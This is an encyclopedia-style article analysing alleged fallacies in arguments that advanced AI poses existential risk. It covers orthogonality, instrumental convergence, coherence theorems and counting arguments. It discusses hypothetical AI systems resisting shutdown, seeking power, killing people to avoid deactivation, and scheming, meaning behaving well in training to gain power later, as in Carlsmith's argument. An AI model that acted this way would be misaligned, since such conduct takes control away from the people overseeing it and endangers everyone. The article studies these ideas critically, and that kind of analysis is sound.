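# Formal fallacies alleged in arguments for existential risk from advanced AI

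## The arguments, and what makes a step in them a fallacy

Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Many critics dispute the facts, because they doubt that anyone will soon build machines that are capable enough or they expect people to keep control of them. Others say the reasoning is faulty. For instance, they say that a supporter has changed a word's meaning partway through the argument, or has treated something merely possible as likely, so the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true.

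The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026); other researchers dispute such figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four times since 2023 that more senior people had given much the same warning. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while a very similar one by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the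 difference largely to timing, since the public had already turned against data centres, and adds that the size of an audience is no evidence that a claim is true.

### The threat argument

The threat argument is that advanced AI is likely enough to cause an existential catastrophe that people should take the danger seriously. It starts from a machine far above human ability, which the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in organism.earth's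 *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Six years earlier, in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had named two ways this could end, utopia and "the extermination of the human race", and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses that most later versions of the argument use. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine that is brilliant in this sense could in principle have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine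 to see what is right and therefore do it, but it establishes little more than that. As Bostrom explains in a footnote, it concerns which combinations are logically possible, and it gives no probability that a machine people build will have a harmful goal.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A machine whose goal is to count grains of sand cannot finish if someone switches it off, and is less likely to finish if someone changes its goal, so it has a reason to resist both. Bostrom argues that certain means raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The best-known illustration is a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which might kill people to stop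 them from deactivating it, or turn their bodies into paperclips. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the machine would do this without malice.

Having some reason to gather power is far from having enough reason to overthrow humanity. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with her own goals in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Taking over the universe would help her find romance, she writes, but it is so expensive and hard that it is never worth considering. A superhuman machine would presumably find it easier, but how much easier is an empirical question that the instrumental convergence thesis alone does not answer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, fail to establish the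 version that the threat argument needs.

Bostrom combined both theses with the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states the central thesis that such an explosion is "a serious possibility" and that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of it. The map also lists the premise that the machine would have the means to take control of any resources on earth, including people.

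Many people who worry about AI rely on a looser version, which Grace put together from her reading and many conversations with them. It runs roughly as follows, with Good's machine added as an opening premise.

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than any human.
2. At least some of these systems will pursue goals.
3. Those goals will probably conflict with human survival or welfare.
4. Systems with such goals will be able to prevail over human opposition.

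So AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe, unless people take special measures to prevent it.

In support of step 2, Grace lists the commercial value of systems that pursue goals by themselves and the chance that training produces such systems unintentionally. The case for step 3 is that nobody knows how to specify human goals or reliably install any chosen goal, and that most other goals would bring a machine into competition with people through instrumental convergence. Step 4 has a fast version, in which an intelligence explosion or some new technology destroys humanity, and a slow version, in which AI systems accumulate resources until they control the future. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits a similar "core argument" into six premises.

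AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* states the final "unless" as an assumption that people make no further special effort against the risk, because the argument is meant to help them decide whether to make one. Someone who expects such efforts to succeed can therefore accept every step and still expect to survive.

### The priority argument

It is also possible to accept the threat argument and think that money should go elsewhere. The priority argument is the argument that lowering this risk should come before other good causes because so much is at stake. In outline it is a multiplication:

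value of an effort = probability of catastrophe × size of the loss × share of the risk that the effort removes

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% probability of killing all 8 billion people now alive, and that a research programme would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. The programme would save an expected 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 8,000 lives. If the same money would save 2,000 lives through malaria treatment, the research programme comes first. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected number falls to 800, so malaria treatment comes first. Supporters who count future generations as part of the loss replace the 8 billion with a vastly larger number, so even a minute probability yields a huge product.

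AI Impacts concludes more cautiously that the threat argument, if it succeeds, is evidence that the problem deserves resources, but that the amount depends on whether anyone can improve the situation and on what other problems there are.

The product above is an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Kasirzadeh's example, a language model has a 1% chance of giving incorrect medical advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This figure is an average over very many consultations, which is one reason to ask whether the same calculation is a good guide to a catastrophe that can happen only once.

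Kasirzadeh uses the example to separate several meanings of "risk". Two that are easy to confuse here are the probability of a bad event and that probability multiplied by the damage. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is a tiny risk in the first sense but may be an enormous one in the second. Anyone who shows that the risk is enormous in the second sense and then speaks as if catastrophe were probable commits the fallacy of equivocation, in which an argument appears to hold together only because it uses one word in two senses.

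The value in an expected value can be money, lives or utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a woman can either take $50,000 for certain or toss a fair coin for $120,000 or nothing. The toss has the higher expected payoff, $60,000, but $50,000 would pay off her debts, and the rest would matter less to her. If her utilities are 0 for nothing, 70 for $50,000 and 100 for $120,000, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50. The certain $50,000 has a utility of 70, so it is the better choice by her own preferences. Much of the dispute over the priority argument concerns what numbers a utility function may assign to very large losses, and whether those numbers may grow without limit.

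### Validity, soundness and formal fallacy

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. A formal fallacy is an argument whose form does not guarantee its conclusion even if all its premises are true.

Someone sees a wet street in the morning and reasons, "If it rained in the night, the street is wet. The street is wet. So it rained in the night." This is a formal fallacy, because a cleaning truck could also have wet the street. Reasoning from rain to a wet street would have been valid, but unsound if the night had been dry.

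Nearly all reasoning about the future is invalid by this strict standard, since no number of past sunrises guarantees another. This is a fault only if someone offers the reasoning as a proof. Most arguments about the future aim only to make their conclusions probable, and the tool for judging them is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Suppose that in 100 days it rained on 15 nights, wetting the street each time, and that the truck wetted it on 5 other mornings. It had rained on 15 of the 20 mornings when the street was wet, so the probability of rain given a wet street is 75%, compared with 15% before anyone looks at the street. The woman at the window therefore had good evidence of rain, even though she committed a formal fallacy.

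The steps of the threat argument are conditional in the same way. Step 3 depends on the probability that goals conflict, given that people have built very capable systems and that those systems pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a version without the hedges, in which people will build systems with goals and will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, so AI systems will control the future. This version is close to valid, but anyone who thinks people might solve the problem will reject one of its premises. Putting "probably" back makes the premises easier to accept but weakens the inference, because several steps can each be probable while their conjunction is improbable. The longer AI Impacts page calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and treats its success as a quantitative question. That seems right, so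 a critic gains little by showing that the argument is not a proof.

A traditional way to test an argument's form is to apply it to a different subject and see whether the result is absurd. Grace tries this with corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from those of humanity at large and can do things far beyond the power of any individual. By the same steps, corporations should destroy the world, yet people do not generally regard them as an existential danger. Defenders can answer that corporations consist of human beings, who restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough. Grace responds that the original argument must then include these differences. Her parallel is good, but it does not expose a formal fallacy. If the form is acceptable and the conclusion is false of corporations, then some premise must be false of corporations, and the reasons given for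 that premise are too weak to establish it for AI without further support. The remedy is to supply that support, and Grace herself says such a gap may be fillable.

Most of the charges against the two arguments are like this one. Some allege an inductive error, in which the evidence supports a conclusion less strongly than the author supposes. Others allege a decision-theoretic error, in which the author uses a bad rule for choosing under uncertainty. These charges are formal only in the loose sense that the critic objects to a pattern of reasoning that would be just as bad in an argument about another subject. Equivocation comes closest to being a formal fallacy in the strict sense, because the argument becomes plainly invalid once each meaning is given its own word.

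| Step | The alleged mistake | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| People will build AI far above human ability | Extending a growth curve beyond the evidence for it | Inductive |
| The systems will pursue goals | Letting "intelligence" or "goal" change meaning between premises | Equivocation |
| The goals will probably conflict with ours | Inferring what is likely from a count of what is possible | Inductive |
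| The systems will be able to prevail | Assuming that AI which improves AI must make progress accelerate | Inductive |
| Catastrophe is likely enough to take seriously | Combining the probabilities of the steps wrongly; using numbers with no basis; making sceptics carry the burden of proof | Inductive |
| Priority argument: probability | Letting a tiny chance of a vast loss outweigh everything else | Decision-theoretic |
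| Priority argument: size of the loss | Using utilities with no upper limit; miscounting the value of the whole future | Decision-theoretic |
| Priority argument: share of the risk removed | Treating a lower risk in this century as safety in all later ones | Inductive |

Another charge is formal in the strictest sense because it alleges a contradiction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the investor Marc Andreessen's case as a list of premises. He objects that believers in the risk imagine AI systems able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails them. But a contradiction has to affirm and deny the same thing, and these claims are about different things. The power to destroy the world is a matter of skill in finding means, while blindly following a bad rule is a matter of which end those means serve. On Bostrom's definition of intelligence, a machine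 can be excellent at finding means and still blindly follow a bad rule. Andreessen may still be right that the combination is unlikely, but that objection is inductive and needs evidence.

### Rejecting a conclusion because an argument for it is bad

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so it is itself a fallacy, called the argument from fallacy, to infer that a claim is false because someone has argued for it badly. Suppose the woman at the window learns that the cleaning truck passed at dawn, as it does on some days whatever the weather. The wet street is then no longer evidence of rain, and her estimate should go back from 75% to 15%, not to zero. Similarly, a reader who discovers a fallacy in the threat argument should return to whatever probability the remaining evidence supports, which may be low or high.

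Some of that evidence may concern other routes to catastrophe. Most versions of the threat argument describe a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" route, in which smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation and surveillance, weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a permanent collapse. People could also use AI against one another. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* describes scenarios with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. None of these routes requires a machine with hostile goals, so refuting step 3 would not rule them out.

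The motives of the people who give the warnings do not settle the matter either. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments fail, and that AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruitment. Even if he is right about recruitment, that does not make any of the four steps defective. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suspects the companies of wanting regulation that keeps out new competitors, and of using talk of extinction to distract from harms they already cause. But he allows that company insiders who are lying about the danger might be telling the truth by accident. Motives affect how far to trust a bare estimate from an insider, since the listener has little except the speaker's word to rely on. They matter much less for an argument that states its premises, because anyone can examine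 those.

Grace's conclusion is a fair model of how to treat a flawed argument. She found gaps in every part of the basic case but still thought existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", because enough of the uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction. She could not see, however, how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

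## Do "intelligence" and "goal" keep one meaning throughout?

A reader can test an argument for equivocation by replacing the suspect word in each premise with the definition that makes that premise true, then checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, a man who picks wild mushrooms might reason that they are natural, that natural food is safe, and that the mushrooms are therefore safe. In his first premise, "natural" means that nobody has added anything to the food, but the second premise is true only if "natural" means something like "eaten for generations without harm". With these definitions substituted, the conclusion no longer follows, because food with nothing added to it has not necessarily been eaten for generations without harm.

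The test also shows how to repair the argument. The man needs a further premise, that people have long eaten every additive-free food without harm, which is false of the death cap mushroom. In other cases the missing premise is plausible, and the defender may be able to repair the argument by supporting it. A defender can also keep to one meaning throughout, and the critic must then show that a premise is false on that meaning. Critics have alleged equivocation on two words in the threat argument, "intelligence" and "goal".

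### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go together with any goal.

So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

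They accept both premises, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and one of its domains is thinking about which goals are worth having, as people do when two of their goals conflict. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. With the definitions written in, the premises become:

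1. A machine far better than people at nearly everything, including thinking about what to aim for, is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any degree of skill at finding means can go together with any goal.

The machine in premise 1 might think about its goals and abandon the harmful ones, so it does not follow that any goal is possible for it. A defender could answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so premise 2 applies to this machine too. Müller and Cannon reply that premise 2 then applies to only one part of the machine's intelligence.

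Müller and Cannon then consider using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises, which puts premise 2 in doubt. A defender would have to maintain that the machine could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never change them as a result, or would change them but fail to act on the change. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so Müller and Cannon ask for substantial new arguments before they accept that a machine that thinks better than people would not do the same.

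If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, premise 1 is in doubt. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is already far better than people at finding winning moves, yet it endangers nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. Writers on AI risk imagine a player that works out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Such a machine would be considering the wider situation beyond the game, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They find it arbitrary that this imagined successor to AlphaGo can apparently think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

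In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals. But it needs a standard to compare them, and until it has decided, that standard is its current goal. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by whether it leads to more paperclips, and so would nearly always keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first machine takes up conservation, and threaten to destroy the first machine and every paperclip in sight if it refuses. The first machine would then give up its goal because doing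 so leads to more paperclips.

If Häggström is right, the line is less arbitrary than it looks, because shutdown affects whether the machine wins at Go, while the thought that other things matter more does not help it win. He adds that an intelligent machine rejects false claims as well as accepting true ones. The claim that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal, is false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and the machine will know that. If "bad" means "reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine can see that the claim is true and carry on anyway, because it has a different goal.

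Häggström concedes that a strong form of moral realism, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", would defeat most of this reasoning. It holds that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. If this is right, a very intelligent machine could not keep paperclips as its final goal, so his assumption that it has such a goal is, as he admits, a little circular. Philosophers dispute every part of this view, and Häggström is sceptical of it. Even if it is true, humans might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a superintelligence that obeyed morality would have a strong reason to turn human bodies into some form of matter that feels more pleasure.

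Häggström proposes treating the Tall Order as one more uncertainty. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true, and gives it a 30% chance of being true. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10% = 7%. Häggström says that the conclusion stands because the risk is still above zero. That test is too weak, since almost anything has a probability above zero and the threat argument's conclusion is that catastrophe is likely enough to take seriously. In this example, though, a 7% risk warrants about as much concern as a 10% risk. A reader would need to be nearly certain that the Tall Order is true to reject the argument because of it.

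So the gap closes if we add the premise that a machine can reason about goals better than people do and still be fairly likely to keep a harmful one. Müller and Cannon discuss a version of this premise in which the machine has moral insight but no moral motivation, and they object that its supporters would have to defend it. They would, but the premise is modest. Plenty of clever people understand a moral argument and ignore it, and the people who do change their goals show only that a machine might do the same. The AlphaGo example also correctly shows that skill in one narrow task is not dangerous in the way premise 1 requires, so the machine must be able to find means in a wide range of situations.

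### Intelligence as a single quantity

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to a different use of the word "intelligence". In autumn 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, Alexander answered its arguments, and Pinker replied in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker's first argument in the letter is that predictions of doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to people, then to AI and to an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

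As a charge of equivocation, this comes to saying that "more intelligent" means "better at many tasks" when supporters cite their evidence and "better at everything that matters" when they draw their conclusion. Written out, the argument is:

1. Each generation of AI is better at many tasks than the one before.
2. A machine that was better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering and whatever else matters in a conflict would prevail over them.

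So some later generation of AI would prevail over people.

The missing premise is that all the abilities in line 2 will improve, and will pass the human level before progress stops.

As evidence, Alexander notes that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any benchmark. Psychologists call the corresponding factor in human test scores *g*, and researchers have found something like it in rats, primates and birds.

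He also appeals to the record. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker replied in 2022 that he doubted it, and that even success would not show that the models were approaching "Artificial General Intelligence (whatever that is)". GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the autumn of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist", 2026) that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

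The record is strong evidence against the view that progress will stop at the present level. However, a common factor is weaker evidence than it seems, because abilities can rise together without reaching the human level at the same time. Suppose a skilled person scores 50 for both programming and managing people, while a model scores 40 for programming and 10 for management. Each new generation of the model doubles its programming score and adds 5 to its management score. The two scores are closely correlated across generations, but the model overtakes the person at programming after one generation and at management only after nine. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, a published exchange with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania suggested that arguments about *g* led people to imagine one linear scale for all species and machines.

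Alexander accepts that AI is now better than people at some things and worse at others, but he argues that if it keeps improving, it will eventually overtake them even in its weak areas. He expects improvement to level off somewhere but sees no reason for that to happen just short of the human level. He also recalls a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that no machine could ever be larger than a person because size has many dimensions. A snake, for instance, may be very long but only a few inches tall. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. The parody refutes the idea that comparisons across several dimensions are always meaningless, but it doesn't show that AI will be ahead on every dimension that matters, as the ship is.

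Pinker's point about observation and experiment does not refute the argument either. A machine does not have to be omniscient to prevail over people, who also have to learn by observation and experiment. This limit may slow a machine down, but how much is a factual question. The argument does not need intelligence to be a single quantity if the premise about improving abilities is true, and that premise depends on evidence about how AI progresses. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related complaint about self-improvement, that David Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design AI systems.

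According to IT之家, Pinker also says in his letter that scenarios like the paperclip machine confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Anyone who inferred the desire from the intelligence would be making that mistake. Bostrom's version avoids it by relying on instrumental convergence instead, though it does assume that the machine has goals.

### Unexploitable agents and expected utility

One argument that advanced AI will have goals starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit the pattern of maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

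- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same goes for any other odds, as long as they are the same in both lotteries.
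- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

An agent that violates an axiom may be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that it willingly makes and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose a purchasing program chooses among three delivery contracts and violates transitivity. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $10 to swap a contract for one it prefers. It begins with contract A and $100. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and $10, then B for C and $10, then A for B and $10. The program accepts all three offers and ends up with contract A and $70. Two more rounds leave it with $10. If only contracts and money matter to it, no utility function fits these choices, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

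Many writers on AI safety have drawn a general lesson from such cases, known as the coherence argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility is open to exploitation.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not be open to exploitation.
3. So they will act as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility pursue goals in the world, and so tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.

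So sufficiently advanced AI systems will pursue goals in the world.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems cited for line 1 and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies the preferences that fit a utility function but does not mention exploitation. The same is true of two later theorems, by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern needlessly bad choices, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

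The completeness axiom causes the most trouble. Thornley imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. But it may still have no preference. It then has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents like this, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in a 2022 book that uses money pumps to defend all four axioms. For example, suppose the agent has the egg and $100, and someone offers it the album in exchange for both. It has no preference either way, so it may accept. Someone then offers it the egg and $99 for the album, and again it may accept. If it makes both trades, it loses a dollar for nothing, even though it knew about both offers in advance.

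Thornley replies that the agent could have declined either offer without choosing anything it liked less. It can avoid the loss by following a rule never to take an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg and $100 for the album, it will keep the album rather than accept the egg and $99. Thornley argues that this rule defeats every money pump against incomplete preferences. He also proves that an agent following the rule never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

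Such an agent can be safe from this money pump without maximising expected utility over its possessions. If it trades the egg and $100 for the album, the album's utility must be at least as high as that of the egg and $100, and therefore higher than that of the egg and $99. But if the agent had started with the album, it might have traded it for the egg and $99, which would require the album's utility to be no higher than that of the egg and $99. No assignment of utilities to the three possessions allows both choices.

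Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concludes that they do not establish those axioms for an agent with incomplete preferences. Even where the money pumps succeed, they show only that rationality requires the axioms. Line 3 is a prediction about machines, so it also needs the claim that advanced machines will be rational in this sense.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to some of this in a comment on Thornley's post. He offered a short theorem: if an agent puts a price on every swap and has circular preferences, someone can pump it for money. Thornley accepted the theorem, but it rules out only circular preferences, and Shah himself had pointed out that putting a price on every swap assumes completeness. Shah also thought it unfair to accuse people of an error because their plain-English summaries of theorems leave out an assumption.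 By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about how badly others had described it. A follow-up post by another writer, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more exactly and proves that it is false in general. The philosopher Adam Bales reaches a similar verdict in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He reconstructs the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility and concludes that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails is instructive for modelling advanced AI.

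A defender can close this gap in the argument by adding the premise that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences and satisfy the other axioms. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and developers might have reason to prevent it. Suppose an agent with complete and transitive preferences is indifferent between shutdown and a plan that earns $10. As Thornley points out, such an agent must prefer any better plan to shutdown, so a plan that earns $11 gives it a reason to avoid the off switch. An agent with a preferential gap could prefer $11 to $10 and still have no preference between shutdown and either plan.

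### Expected utility and goals in the world

Shah had earlier attacked line 4 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He accepts that a superintelligent agent will look coherent to people, because it could notice any lapse that they could. But they can infer very little from this about what it will do, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot in fact does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. Likewise, the purchasing program that paid $90 to end up where it began did as well as it could under a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact series of trades and 0 to every other.

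This is an equivocation on "goal". In line 3, an agent has a goal if its choices fit some assignment of numbers to possible histories of the world, and the robot qualifies. In line 4, an agent has a goal if it steers the world towards some outcome and would do so in many different circumstances. The robot doesn't do this, and it has no use for money or power. Once the two senses have different names, line 4 is false of some agents that satisfy line 3. Another reply to Shah, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

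Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tries to supply such a connection. She points out that Shah's argument is about logical implication, whereas probability is what matters. Coherence might leave every kind of behaviour possible and still make some kinds much more likely than others. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function to fit its behaviour, since coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences.

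Grace illustrates this with an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off in return for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evenings only, when $5 would have bought unrestricted access. An observer could say that the program simply wanted this series of purchases. But if it wants both a good membership and money for its owner, and weighs them differently from one purchase to the next, then it has a reason to change by its own standards, and so do its makers. Grace expects most such changes to leave an agent wanting much the same things as before but pursuing them with less waste, which would make it look more goal-directed.

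She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. She also says that coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* finds that these arguments do not rule out any behaviour, but that systems probably become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

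Grace's argument is good, but it depends on what the system aims at to begin with. As a program becomes more consistent, it gets better at achieving its existing aim, whether that is getting money for its owner or only following a fixed procedure. To close this second gap, the argument needs the premise that advanced AI systems will mainly pursue outcomes in the world. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for this premise that don't rely on coherence theorems. Grace's list of reasons to expect goal-directed systems, such as their commercial value, may include some, and companies do train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks.

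Even then, the meaning of "goal" can shift. An agent that books a flight has a goal in the sense of line 4, since it will try another airline if the first is full. But it may have no preferences about anything after the booking, in which case it has little use for power that would take years to acquire. Theorems about power-seeking also depend on assumptions about what kinds of goals agents have. For the threat argument to work, an AI system's goals must be broad and lasting enough to make resisting humans worthwhile. Evidence that AI systems complete tasks does not by itself show that they have such goals.

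## From "possible" to "likely": counting arguments about AI goals

Step 3 of the threat argument is that if advanced AI systems have broad and lasting goals, those goals will probably conflict with human survival or welfare. The orthogonality thesis cannot support that "probably", because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. It is a mistake to show that a brilliant machine could want paperclips above all else and then assume that it would.

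Supporters of the threat argument often try to get from "possible" to "likely" by counting goals. They say that many goals are bad for us and few are good, so a machine will probably end up with a bad one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. If only one of a library's 100,000 shelf places is right for a cookbook, someone shelving it blindfolded will almost certainly put it in the wrong place, but a librarian who can read the label will nearly always get it right. The count therefore matters only if the process that gives machines their goals is more like the blindfolded person than the librarian.

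### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

A modern AI model starts as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. A procedure called gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps so that the network scores better on its training tasks. If the finished model has goals, they come from this process rather than from code in which developers spelled them out.

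Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model would know that it was in training, and it might behave well so that training did not change its goals. One argument for expecting schemers runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming must have a fairly specific goal.
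2. A schemer can do well in training with almost any long-term goal.
3. So more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training.

So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in each training run. A non-schemer that scores well must want coins in that run, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or as many staples. Either goal gives it a reason to collect coins now, if scheming is a good way to gain power. Carlsmith has doubts about that condition, partly because training might keep changing a model's goals even while it behaves perfectly.

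A cruder argument counts all possible goals, including those that would do badly in training. Carlsmith compares this to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not a working car. The argument about schemers avoids this mistake by counting only goals that would do well in training, where many different goals could produce the same behavior.

Even so, Carlsmith says it is unclear how to justify the step from "more" to "probably". He calls the version that takes this step the strict counting argument and gives more weight to a "hazy" one, in which a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. He estimates that standard methods would produce a schemer about 25% of the time, if the model had goals and understood its situation well enough to scheme.

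### The principle of indifference

The strict version relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to expect one more than another. This works well for the six faces of a die, but there is often more than one way to divide up the possibilities, which is a problem for the rule.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a man called Bob, who ate at a restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. From that information alone, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 83% (10/12) if we treat each restaurant as equally likely, but 33% (1/3) if we treat each cuisine as equally likely.

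Goals raise the same difficulty. Carlsmith sorts models that do well in training into four kinds: those that want what the developers rewarded, those that want something closely correlated with it, those that want the reward itself, and schemers. Equal probabilities for the four kinds make a schemer 25% likely, while equal probabilities for every individual goal make one almost certain. (Carlsmith's own estimate is also 25%, but he reached it by weighing many considerations, and the match is a coincidence.)

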